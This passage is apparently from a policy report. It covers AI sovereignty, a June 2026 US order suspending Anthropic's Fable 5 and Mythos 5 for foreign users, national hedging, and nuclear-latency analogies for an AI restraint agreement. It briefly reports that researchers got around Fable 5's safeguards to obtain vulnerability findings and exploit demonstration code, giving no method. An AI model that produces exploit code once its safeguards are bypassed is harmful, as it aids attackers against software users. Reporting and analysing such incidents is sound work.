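China may have had other motives for its guidance against buying the chips. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* mentions a worry in Beijing that the chips could contain hidden vulnerabilities, since they had to pass through the United States on their way to China. It also cites a Reuters report that unspecified changes on the American side had triggered the guidance. If that is correct, Beijing may have been bargaining over the terms of sale as well as protecting its industry.

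The refusal left Chinese AI companies short of chips, but they made progress without Nvidia. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's processors for both training and inference, according to Blockport. Alibaba said that its own chips had reached mass production. American export controls had been pushing Chinese companies toward domestic chips for three years, so the purchase ban was only part of the cause.

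Few other states could follow China's example, because they have neither a chip industry nor a market big enough to support one. But the episode is still a warning for providers, because China refused the H200 even though it was better than the chip the United States had offered before the cutoff. Threatening to withhold the H200 then gave the United States little leverage, because China was already keeping it out.

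### The June 2026 suspension

In April 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, shared a model called Mythos with a small group of companies because it thought the model was too good at finding security flaws in software to release widely. It later extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. On June 9 it released two new models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations for defending computer systems.

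Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

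*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes businesses whose work stopped partway through. Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the order bound Anthropic regardless of platform. Legal commentators called the order the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model, rather than against chips or model weights.

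The letter did not explain the government's security concern in any detail. According to Anthropic, officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests were sound, the order did very little to keep these capabilities from attackers.

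Some observers suspected a political motive. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former administration official, who said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security. Ball also pointed out that the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China while keeping Britain from using the best American models.

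The U.S. government eased the restrictions in stages. On June 26 the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. These were over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 returned first for American organizations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners.

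To end the cutoff, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for joint research. Foreign governments had no similar way to end the cutoff. A state that loses benefits for breaking a promise can offer to keep it again, but these governments had no conduct of their own to reverse.

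OpenAI also had to limit a release, offering its new GPT-5.6 models on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. The Next Web (2026) reported that there were about 20 partners and that Washington had approved each one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government requested the limit and that such a process should not become the long-term default. The government later dropped this restriction too, but Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have since accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems.

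The cutoff was arbitrary for foreign users, since none of their governments had broken a promise to the United States. It was also mild, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Few organizations could have come to depend on it, and its users could go back to the models they had used the week before. Organizations using Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems probably lost more. A similar order covering every American model would do far more damage if hospitals and tax offices had been using those models for several years.

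### Responses in Europe, Canada, India and Britain

European politicians reacted quickly. President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Politicians ranging from the French centrist Gabriel Attal to the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders called for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

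New money was much harder to find. In the table, the European and British sums come from Woodward and Rogoyski.

| Where | Measure | Money | Status | Did it predate the June order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | InvestAI, with four or five sites of about 100,000 chips each | €200 billion | Target for investment | Yes |
| EU | Technology sovereignty package | No total reported | Presented by the Commission | Yes, by days |
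| EU | Action plan on cybersecurity and AI | No total reported | Plan for testing models and gaining secure access | No, July |
| EU and Canada | Partnership that could explore alternatives to American AI | None reported | Under discussion in October | No |
| India | Four new computing programs | No total reported | Added in the first half of 2026 | Mostly or entirely |
| India | National AI fund | ₹500 billion a year (about $5 billion) | Proposal | No |
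| Britain | Twentyfold expansion of public computing power by 2030 | £2 billion | Committed | Yes |
| Britain | Sovereign AI Unit | £500 million | Launched in April 2026 | Yes |
| Britain | AI hardware plan, including a £750 million supercomputer | £1.1 billion | Planned | Published the same month |

The EU's technology sovereignty package came out in the week before the shutdown, according to Wang's *In the age of AI sovereignty anxiety*, so it was not a response to the order. When Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, presented the package, she said one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems (quoted in Chavez 2026, *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*). European officials already feared a cutoff before the order gave them an example of one.

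The European Commission's action plan, which followed in July, aims to improve Europe's ability to test AI models and to create "structured mechanisms" for secure access to advanced ones, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. This is closer to seeking more reliable access from the existing supplier than to finding a replacement.

Canada's response is mainly diplomatic. Reiners reported in October that Canada and the EU were looking to combine their bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI. Canada had set aside C$2 billion for domestic AI computing in 2024, long before the order.

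Within two days, the shutdown set off a debate in India, Anthropic's second-largest market. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, reports proposals for the annual fund in the table and calls to use open-source and Chinese models. India's government had not committed the money. It did launch computing programs, but these followed an AI summit in Delhi in February.

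Britain has spent heavily for its size, but its plans were under way before the restrictions. Its hardware plan came out in June, only days after them, which is too little time to design a supercomputer. Isambard-AI, the country's leading AI supercomputer, draws about 5 megawatts. A single frontier training cluster needs 25 to 35 times as much, so Britain is buying the capacity to run and test models and to train modest ones. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is "chiefly diplomatic rather than technical", because no affordable amount of British hardware would secure access to American frontier models.

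Only one item in the table, an Indian proposal that may never become policy, can therefore be shown to be a response to the June order. Budgets take longer than six months to change, so it is too early to conclude that governments ignored the order.

### The EU's request for guaranteed access

While Fable 5 was still offline, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure critical minerals and the AI supply chain. France had held up membership until it received informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American export controls, such as those on chipmaking machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign. His main request, according to Reiners, was a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and models, but he did not receive even an informal one.

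Europe therefore kept control of ASML's machines, which the United States needs to make the most advanced chips, but got no promise of access to American AI chips and models. The machines may still give Europe some protection, since the United States would risk losing them if it cut off European users. But the EU would have to be willing to withhold them, which would be expensive for ASML and might provoke retaliation.

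At the G7 summit in mid-June, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models, which is weaker than a guarantee. Granados Hernández, in *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*, warns that this would make access a privilege that Washington could remove at will, and that allies would scramble to stay on the list. According to AI Directory, Virkkunen said the United States should avoid "discriminatory" steps against partners such as the EU.

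Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026) that trusted partners should help make the rules, instead of having rules imposed on them, so that all of them could apply similar standards. Such consultation might have prevented an order that treated allied governments and hostile hackers identically, though it would not prevent every cutoff.

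The United States also wants to sell these countries more AI. Its AI exports program is assembling packages of American chips, cloud services and models, as GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that buyers of these packages insist on enforceable guarantees of continued service. Buyers can negotiate such guarantees much more easily before they sign than after they have rebuilt their public services around the product.

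### What sovereign AI projects are made of

The best count of government hedging is the Sovereign AI Index from CNAS, a Washington think tank. It covers government-backed projects that put substantial public money into domestic computing, models or data for strategic reasons. By the end of June 2026, it listed 184 projects in 67 countries. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 41 new projects in the first half of 2026, down from 51 in the previous six months.

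Infrastructure, meaning data centers and programs that give researchers and companies access to computing power, rose from 62% of new projects in the second half of 2025 to 80% in the first half of 2026. The order came less than three weeks before the end of that period, so nearly all of the rise must have had other causes.

Infrastructure's share of new government projects rose from 62% to 80% mainly because governments started fewer model and data projects. Based on these percentages, they started about 32 infrastructure projects in the second half of 2025 and about 33 in the next six months. The higher share therefore does not reflect a sudden rush to build data centers, although governments did keep building them at a record pace.

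Most of these projects still depend on the United States. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that more than three-fifths of the projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those include an American company. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a national data center only moves dependence on American technology to another layer rather than ending it.

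Replacing rented computing with its own Nvidia chips can be worthwhile for a government. It still depends on Nvidia, but it has much longer to prepare for the consequences of a cutoff.

The index lists about 63 projects to develop national models. Of these, 25 disclose an existing model that they build on, in most cases a foreign open-weight one, and 14 of the 25 use Llama, from the American company Meta. Another 21 projects train models from scratch. The rest do not say, so the number resting on foreign models could be as high as about 40. (CNAS also says that from-scratch models make up about 40% of model projects, which is hard to reconcile with 21 out of 63.)

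A government that has copied Llama's weights depends on Meta only for future versions, though it still needs a supplier of chips. Some governments now use Chinese models too, so that they rely less on any one developer. Projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE are built on Alibaba's Qwen.

Most models trained from scratch are small. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Models trained from scratch can still be good enough for particular jobs. The canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, the Swiss national model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

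A few projects are large enough to matter for an agreement on restraint. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained a South Korean national model, A.X K1, on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s for about 73 days. According to CNAS, the model has 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active at a time, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Multiplying active parameters by tokens and then by six, a common rule of thumb, gives roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, about twice the ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. South Korea has made no promise to limit its training, but it would have to give up this kind of project to join such an agreement.

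The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed spending, and 40% of the countries in the index have only one project. CNAS's totals include announced plans as well as money already spent, so even the largest programs may turn out smaller than they appear.

### Running models or building them

Woodward and Rogoyski advise states without frontier developers to stop trying to match the leaders and to adopt several layers of safeguards instead. They recommend negotiating for guaranteed access, keeping domestic machines that can run capable models, and storing the weights of open models locally. They also recommend sharing larger facilities with neighboring states, training engineers, and fixing ordinary weaknesses in computer security. They estimate that enough domestic capacity to run models for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds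 of millions of dollars, and that adapting an open model to a national language would cost less than $10 million.

They also recommend that important organizations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, keep an open-weight model as a fallback, and regularly practice switching over. An organization that has never tried its fallback could discover during a cutoff that its staff do not know how to use it, or that its software works only with the model it has lost.

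Almost all of this is fallback capacity, which an agreement on restraint could probably allow. But the layers have weaknesses. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, well above the 16 that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. The fallback may also be worst at exploiting software vulnerabilities, the job governments most want frontier models for. When British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 41 recent vulnerabilities to exploit, it never gained full control of the targeted program, whereas the best closed models did so in about 20 cases.

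*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) uses the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best AI systems and cheap or open alternatives. It combines the size of this premium with the speed of AI progress to get four scenarios: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. The United States then has both the means and the motive to restrict its best models, and the world divides into countries with and without them.

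The frontier premium also affects how well a stored open-weight model insures a country against losing access to the best models. When the premium is small, the country loses little in a cutoff, and the stored model replaces most of what is lost. As the premium grows, the country loses more and the stored model replaces a smaller share of it, so the reserve offers the least protection when a cutoff would do the most harm.

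That is one reason Winter-Levy and his co-authors favor securing a supply-chain position the United States cannot easily do without. They think this would help in almost any scenario, especially the dangerous ones. But few countries have a company like ASML, and creating one could take decades.

*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* describes Leicht's more ambitious idea, in which a coalition of middle powers would pay for its own frontier AI company. The company would hire top engineers, give them enormous computing power and protect them from political interference. It might never make a profit, but governments would pay for it as they pay for warplanes, to have it when they need it. Leicht expects the United States to retaliate with tariffs, cuts in intelligence sharing, or a ban on Nvidia chips. The coalition would have to respond by threatening to withhold its own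 supplies, including ASML's machines.

If it worked, an allied lab would protect its members against a cutoff more completely than the other options, since they could still train new models. But building one under an agreement on restraint would be breakout. If middle powers started one before an agreement existed, they would also have to be paid to close it, and their engineers would keep what they had learned. A provider that hopes for such an agreement later therefore has a reason to offer reliable access now.

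### Hosting data centers in return for access

In *Cut Off*, Leicht proposes a cheaper option, in which countries offer American companies land and subsidized electricity for data centers in return for contracts that guarantee access to frontier models. If a company broke its contract, the host could cut off the power, leaving the company with an expensive building it couldn't use. If the American government ordered companies to cut off access to the models, it would anger those companies. Unlike Iran in the Eurodif dispute, the host would have the valuable plant on its own territory.

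Forethought makes a similar case and adds that countries could use American AI more widely, or buy shares in the companies that make it, so that cutting those countries off would cost the companies more. Wider use also means a country would lose more if it were cut off, so wider use protects the country only if the companies can restrain their government.

In June 2026 Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening, even though it was worth nearly $1 trillion and had just filed to sell shares to the public. A contract with a foreign government would not have excused it from American law. Commercial pressure may help explain why the shutdown lasted only 19 days. But the order also cut off American customers, and one that spared them would create less pressure at home.

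The UAE comes closest to testing the hosting idea. It has an agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus, and in return it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Its users still lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 along with everyone else, under an order based on nationality from which hosting gave the UAE no exemption. This was not a fair test, however, because the campus was unfinished and its best-known American partner is OpenAI, not Anthropic.

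### How likely another cutoff is

Reiners thinks Europeans have drawn the wrong lesson from June. He argues that the administration reacted hastily to a reported security flaw and used export controls because it had no other tool. He adds that it could coerce its allies without telling some of America's most profitable companies to turn away customers. He thinks fear of a "kill switch" is now pushing Europe away from American technology for little reason, and that Washington could ease that fear by guaranteeing access.

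He is probably right about the motive, but a state that needs insurance cares about how likely it is to lose service, whatever the reason. A hospital whose system is shut down is no better off if the order was a mistake. The events of June showed that arbitrary cutoffs can result from something foreign governments cannot influence, in this case a dispute between the American government and an American company about software safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski add that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works.

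AI has been compared with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000, and afterward it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, and China and Russia invested in theirs. Together the alternatives cost tens of billions of dollars. Europe had other reasons to want Galileo, including contracts for its space industry, but the possibility of losing GPS was a strong argument for building it, even without an actual cutoff.

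A guarantee might therefore have to be very specific before a recipient would stop hedging. Chavez argues that the United States cannot credibly promise never to cut off an ally, but that it can set clear rules for when it would, and eventually write them into law. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy for those who lose access. With two weeks' notice in June, Anthropic might have been able to install its new filter before anyone lost service. But a government that believes a dangerous model is already in the wrong hands will not want to wait two weeks.

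## Whether latent capability weakens restraint

If no guarantee of access is firm enough to stop recipients from hedging, an agreement on frontier AI will have to coexist with some latent capability. That could damage the agreement in three ways. A recipient with a reserve of capability loses less if the provider cuts off access as punishment, so the threat of a cutoff deters it less. It can also break out of the agreement faster, which leaves the provider less time to notice and respond. Other states can see what the recipient has built more easily than what it intends, so they may suspect cheating and start hedging themselves, or attack the reserve while it is still vulnerable.

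Latent capability could also support restraint. A government is more willing to sign a deal if it has a fallback in case the deal fails. Latent capability may also satisfy officials, generals or companies who would otherwise push for frontier AI itself. And a provider has less to gain from threatening to cut off a recipient that could manage without it.

In the earlier worked example, softening the penalty alone gave a compliant recipient a reason to cheat. The figures in that example were invented, so they do not measure how strong these effects are in practice. The best evidence comes from states that could have built nuclear weapons, most of which did not.

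### How many latent states built the bomb

Most research on nuclear latency counts a state as latent if it has a working plant to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, because getting the fissile material is the hardest part of building a bomb. By this measure, *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts 32 states that have been latent at some time. Ten of them built nuclear weapons. Another 17 had a weapons program but stopped short of a weapon. Only five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) had purely civilian programs.

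Ten out of 32 is the wrong rate for judging a promise of restraint, because nine of the ten had not joined the NPT when they built their first weapons. Two of them, the United States and the Soviet Union, built their first plants to make bombs, so latency was just a stage of construction. Among the latent states that joined the treaty as non-nuclear members, only North Korea went on to make a bomb, although Iraq and Libya broke the treaty while trying. Restraint and latent capability can evidently coexist for decades, but many of these states, like Japan, also had inspections and American security guarantees to hold them to their promises.

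The civilian label is also less certain than it looks. *Influence without Arms* (Fuhrmann 2024) examines what leaders in ten countries believed about their own latent capability. In one of them, Spain, the newspaper *El País* reported in 1987 that officials saw the country's capacity to make nuclear weapons as a powerful deterrent against North African states.

The political scientists Eleonora Mattiacci and Benjamin Jones found in 2016 that latency made states more likely to start a weapons program and also more likely to abandon one. They attribute both results to dual-use plants, which make a program easier to start and to resume, so a government that starts one gives up less by stopping.

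This supports the idea that a latent option can satisfy people who want the bomb. Brazilian officials wrote in a secret 1978 document that latency increased their country's bargaining power, according to Fuhrmann. A government that thinks it already has some of a bomb's benefits has less reason to build one. Whitlark and Mehta suggest that the United States could use this deliberately, by letting a country such as Saudi Arabia keep enrichment if it renounced weapons. In preliminary work with two colleagues, they found no clear sign that sanctions, diplomacy or force make states give up latent capability. If those methods don't work, negotiators who insist on removing it may get no agreement.

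An agreement on restraint can add to latent capability. *Latency* (2022) finds that joining the nuclear nonproliferation regime contributes to a member's ability to build a nuclear weapon quickly. The regime promises its members civilian nuclear technology, much of which has military uses. A provider that offered chips and technical training in exchange for restraint on AI would create a similar problem. It could largely avoid this by offering money or hosted access instead, but it can withdraw these benefits fastest, so recipients would have more reason to hedge.

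### Whether latency makes a state safer

States with latent capability should be attacked more often than others if that capability provokes rivals, and less often if it deters them. Researchers using much the same data have reached opposite conclusions.

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) introduced the main data set, which covers 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants in 31 countries from 1939 to 2012. A later version by Fuhrmann covers about 250 plants in 33 countries. Mehta and Whitlark used the 2015 data in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), which they summarize in *The Iran nuclear deal isn't so great for Iran* for Good Authority.

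| Study | Period | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann and Tkach | 1945–2000 | Latent states and other states as targets of military disputes | Latent states nearly 40% less likely to be targeted |
| Mehta and Whitlark | 1945–2012 | Latent states and other states on attacks, crises, aid and sanctions | Little evidence of fewer attacks; less aid and more sanctions |
| Fuhrmann | 1946–2010 | Pairs of rivals before and after one becomes latent | UN votes 8–12% more alike if the program is restrained, 10–32% less alike if the state is racing for a bomb |

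Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counts. Fuhrmann and Tkach include every militarized dispute, even if one side only made threats or moved troops. Mehta and Whitlark look at violent disputes. A latent capability might discourage a rival from making casual threats without stopping one that has already decided to attack.

Fuhrmann's later work separates latent states by their aims. He classes a program as restrained if the state was not trying to build a weapon as fast as it could, so hedging counts as restrained. Besides the closer voting, he finds that restrained latent states went through fewer international crises and that their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. When a state was racing for a bomb, the same kind of plant led to arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack.

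That is the most useful result for an agreement on AI, because it suggests that other states respond to what they think a capability is for. A hedge need not set off a race if the state can convince its rivals that it will go no further. UN votes are a rather indirect measure of security, though, and a government may vote more like its rival out of fear.

### Why latent states are hard to compare with others

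Governments choose whether to build enrichment plants, and the states that build them differ from the states that don't. Whitlark and Mehta find that alliances, long-running rivalries and economic capacity make a state more likely to develop latent nuclear capability, while energy needs generally do not.

Simply comparing states with and without latent capability can therefore make latency appear to cause dangers that came before it. Suppose 20 states with dangerous rivals each face a 10% chance of attack every year, while 80 others each face a 2% chance. Ten of the endangered states build enrichment plants, which have no effect on anyone's behavior. The latent states are then attacked at a rate of 10% a year and the other 90 at about 2.9%, so the plants appear to have more than tripled the danger.

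The error can also make latency look like a better deterrent than it is, if a data set has many countries like the Netherlands. Rich countries with powerful allies can afford enrichment plants, and few governments would attack them even if they had none. *Almost nuclear* controls for some of these differences, but Fuhrmann and Tkach call their results preliminary and describe them as a correlation.

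Fuhrmann's later method deals with more of the problem. He matches each pair of rivals in which one became latent with similar pairs in which neither did, then compares how voting changed in each group. This accounts for lasting differences between the groups, but not for a change that happens at the same time as the plant opens, such as a new government that wants both nuclear technology and better relations with its neighbor. The distinction between restrained and racing states has the same weakness, since a state may stay restrained because its relations with a rival are already improving for reasons unrelated to latency.

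The motives for latency may also be changing. Russia has more than 40% of the world's uranium enrichment capacity, and the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. Some countries are therefore considering their own enrichment plants as a hedge against supply shocks, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute. A recipient that fears an arbitrary AI cutoff would be more like these countries than like the Cold War states that make up most of the data.

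### Latency as a bargaining tool

In March 1977 the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč warned that his country, which had a small reprocessing plant, would build nuclear weapons if it were attacked. Whether it did so, he said, "depends least of all on Yugoslavia". *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the first chapter of Fuhrmann's book, uses the case to show that such a threat includes a promise not to build the bomb if others leave the state alone. A recipient of AI benefits could similarly threaten to resume frontier development after an arbitrary cutoff and promise restraint as long as the benefits continue.

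Volpe (2023), in *Leveraging Latency*, studies how Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran used their nuclear programs to seek concessions from stronger powers. A state with very little capability can't credibly threaten to build a bomb, while one on the brink of having a bomb can't credibly promise to stop. Volpe finds that states bargain best in between, at about the point where they can produce bomb material. This may help explain why Mehta and Whitlark found that latency did not, on the whole, help states win concessions in a crisis, since their sample included states well short of that point and well beyond it.

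Fuhrmann identifies three ways latency could deter an attack. A rival might fear that the victim would build a nuclear weapon afterward, that it would build one during the war and use it, or that it already had one in secret. But in all three cases, the punishment comes late, building a bomb is costly for the state that threatens it, and the threat itself may provoke an attack.

In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (August 2026), Fuhrmann returned to the conditions that give a state its best chance of gaining influence from latent nuclear capability. The state must be able to make bomb material, the stakes must be high enough for its threat to be believable, and it must reassure others that it is not bent on building a weapon. He still considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan well placed, but calls the path to influence "rocky and uncertain".

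Iran's recent wars are a hard case for this theory. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) argues that by 2025 Iran met all three conditions: it could make enough material for a bomb within weeks, its vital interests were at stake, and American and Israeli intelligence agreed that its leader had not ordered a weapon. For a while its latency seemed to work. The United States talked its European allies out of censuring Iran at the IAEA in November 2023 and March 2024, partly because it feared Iran would expand its program. Iranian officials later began openly threatening to build a bomb if Iran was attacked, but Israel struck anyway.

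Israel spared Iran's enrichment plants in October 2024. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* attributes this more to American pressure on Israel than to Iran's threats, because Israel bombed the plants in June 2025, after a new American president had stopped objecting. It concludes that Iran's program was advanced enough to worry its enemies but still so vulnerable that they were tempted to attack it.

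A defender of the theory could plausibly reply that Iran failed to reassure anyone, because its officials were threatening to build a bomb while its scientists quietly moved closer to one. But if outsiders can tell whether a state was restrained enough only after someone attacks it, the theory is hard to test, and a government would be unwise to rely on it for its security.

### Escape clauses

The argument that states join agreements more readily when they have a way out is best developed in research on trade. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner (2001) start from the fact that a government signing an agreement does not know what pressure it will later face at home. World trade rules let a government temporarily restrict imports that are seriously damaging one of its industries, and its trading partners can expect something in return.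 Rosendorff and Milner show that such escape clauses can make agreements easier to reach and longer-lasting, provided that governments must give something up to use them.

The loss a government takes by using the clause has to fall within a range. Suppose the government would gain 2 by breaking a trade agreement in an ordinary year, and 10 in a year when imports threaten a politically powerful industry. If the loss is 5, the government uses the clause only in the bad year and then goes back to complying. If the loss is 1, it uses the clause every year and the agreement barely restrains it. If the loss is 15, it never uses the clause. It then has to put up with the damage or break the agreement outright, and if it foresees this, it may refuse to sign.

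Restart capacity would give the legal right to leave an AI agreement practical value. The NPT allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and an AI agreement would probably have a similar clause. But a state would gain little by withdrawing if its researchers had emigrated and its large clusters were gone. A government that expects this may prefer not to join.

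The trade argument also assumes that the damage from using the clause is limited and temporary. A government can lift a tariff, but it cannot reliably recall a dangerous AI model once copies have spread. If the model escapes human control, no compensation would help.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 states could build frontier AI. Under a strict agreement that permits no reserves, 15 states join and each has a 0.1% chance of breakout per year, while the five outside each have a 5% chance per year of building it. Under a looser agreement, all 20 join, but their reserves raise each member's chance of breakout to 0.5% per year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one state builds frontier AI within ten years is 93% under the strict agreement and 63% under the looser one.

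In this example, wider participation makes the world safer even though each original member becomes five times as likely to break out. The advantage disappears if reserves raise a member's yearly chance of breaking out above about 1.3%. A 63% chance that someone uses the escape clause within ten years would be unremarkable in a trade agreement. But if one breakout could be catastrophic, neither agreement is good enough, and lowering the risk for every state matters more than choosing between them.

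An agreement can offer a way out without permitting frontier training. Fallback capacity may be enough for a government that mainly fears being trapped into depending on a provider. The agreement could also let a recipient suspend some lesser duties after an arbitrary cutoff, such as limits on buying chips for inference, while the ban on frontier training stayed in force. These terms might attract a government that mainly wants insurance, but would not attract one that wants to keep the option of frontier AI for its own sake.

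### Which arguments carry over to AI

The danger that insurance weakens the threat of a cutoff is probably greater for AI than it was for nuclear energy. Japan's plutonium and Iran's centrifuges could replace only a small part of the fuel those countries needed, so their hedges did little to free them from foreign suppliers. A stored model and a thousand chips can replace much of what a government loses when a provider cuts it off, so the provider has less leverage, at least while open-weight models stay close to the frontier.

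The loss of warning time also applies to AI, but mainly to restart capacity. A state with that capacity would have difficulty finding Volpe's middle ground and even more difficulty staying in it. A nuclear program reaches it by building a particular kind of plant, whereas an AI cluster's potential keeps growing as training methods improve. As that potential grew, the state's threat to resume development would become more believable and its promise of restraint less believable, even if its policy had not changed.

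AI also has no equivalent of a nuclear test, which seismic stations around the world can detect and which leaves little doubt that a state has broken out. A forbidden training run ends quietly inside a data center, and the resulting model may look much like a permitted one until somebody tests it thoroughly. Because a training limit is only a rough guide to danger, a recipient could also develop dangerous capabilities without its leaders deciding to break out.

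The everyday uses of chips also make intent harder to judge and give a dishonest recipient a good excuse. Whitlark and Mehta note that even latent states that are not hedging may struggle to convince others that they aren't, and governments with large AI clusters would have the same trouble.

Openness seems to help. Whitlark and Mehta, working with Mattiacci, found that the United States was more likely to approach latent states cooperatively when their programs were open. In the 2015 data, 21 of the 31 states built at least one plant covertly, and all 21 arguably had weapons programs. A recipient that declares its clusters and lets inspectors see what they run gives up some privacy but is easier to distinguish from a state with something to hide. An undeclared cluster would then be a much clearer warning than a large declared one.

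Nuclear programs have mostly alarmed particular rivals. India began its program after China's first test in 1964, and Pakistan became interested in nuclear weapons because of India. The evidence for longer chains is mixed. Frontier AI could worry many more governments at once because a system that is good at cyberattacks, for example, can reach targets in any country.

How far hedging spreads depends strongly on how many states react to each new hedge. If each hedge leads on average k other states to hedge, and k is less than 1, a single hedge eventually produces an average of 1/(1−k) hedges, counting itself. This is about 1.4 when k is 0.3, and 10 when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, hedging can spread to every state that can afford it. Nobody knows what k would be for AI. High costs would keep it down, since few countries can pay for a cluster able to train a frontier model. It should also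 be much lower for fallback capacity than for restart capacity, because a state's ability to keep services such as its tax office running doesn't threaten its neighbors.

However, breakout might be less attractive if several countries hedge. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, anticipated that a nation might one day seize the nuclear plants on its territory. According to New Paradigms Forum, the report's answer was that other nations would have their own plants, so the seizure would not leave them at a disadvantage. In 1984 the disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell similarly proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the means to rebuild them.

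Schell's world never came about, so there is no historical evidence on whether it would have been stable. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz thought it would be unstable. A halt to frontier AI would create a very similar situation, because the United States and China would both keep the knowledge needed to start again. Each country's ability to restart could then deter the other from doing so, as long as each expected its rival to notice a breakout and catch up before the lead became decisive. If either doubted this, it would have reason to restart first. Smaller recipients would add little to this balance, since most would take years to catch up.

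A latent option is less likely to satisfy people who want the real thing in AI than in nuclear weapons. A bomb works mostly by threat, so a state that could build one may gain some of the influence without building it. Frontier AI is valuable mainly because people use it. Having a cluster that could train a better model doesn't help anyone discover drugs or write software until somebody trains the model. A domestic laboratory that builds smaller, permitted models might satisfy a government's wish for prestige or for skilled jobs, but not a general who wants the best available system for cyberwarfare.

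Insurance should still make a provider less tempted to abuse its position, but it deters little besides deliberate pressure. When the United States restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it asked nothing of foreign governments, so reserves abroad would have made the shutdown easier to bear but given it no reason to hold back.
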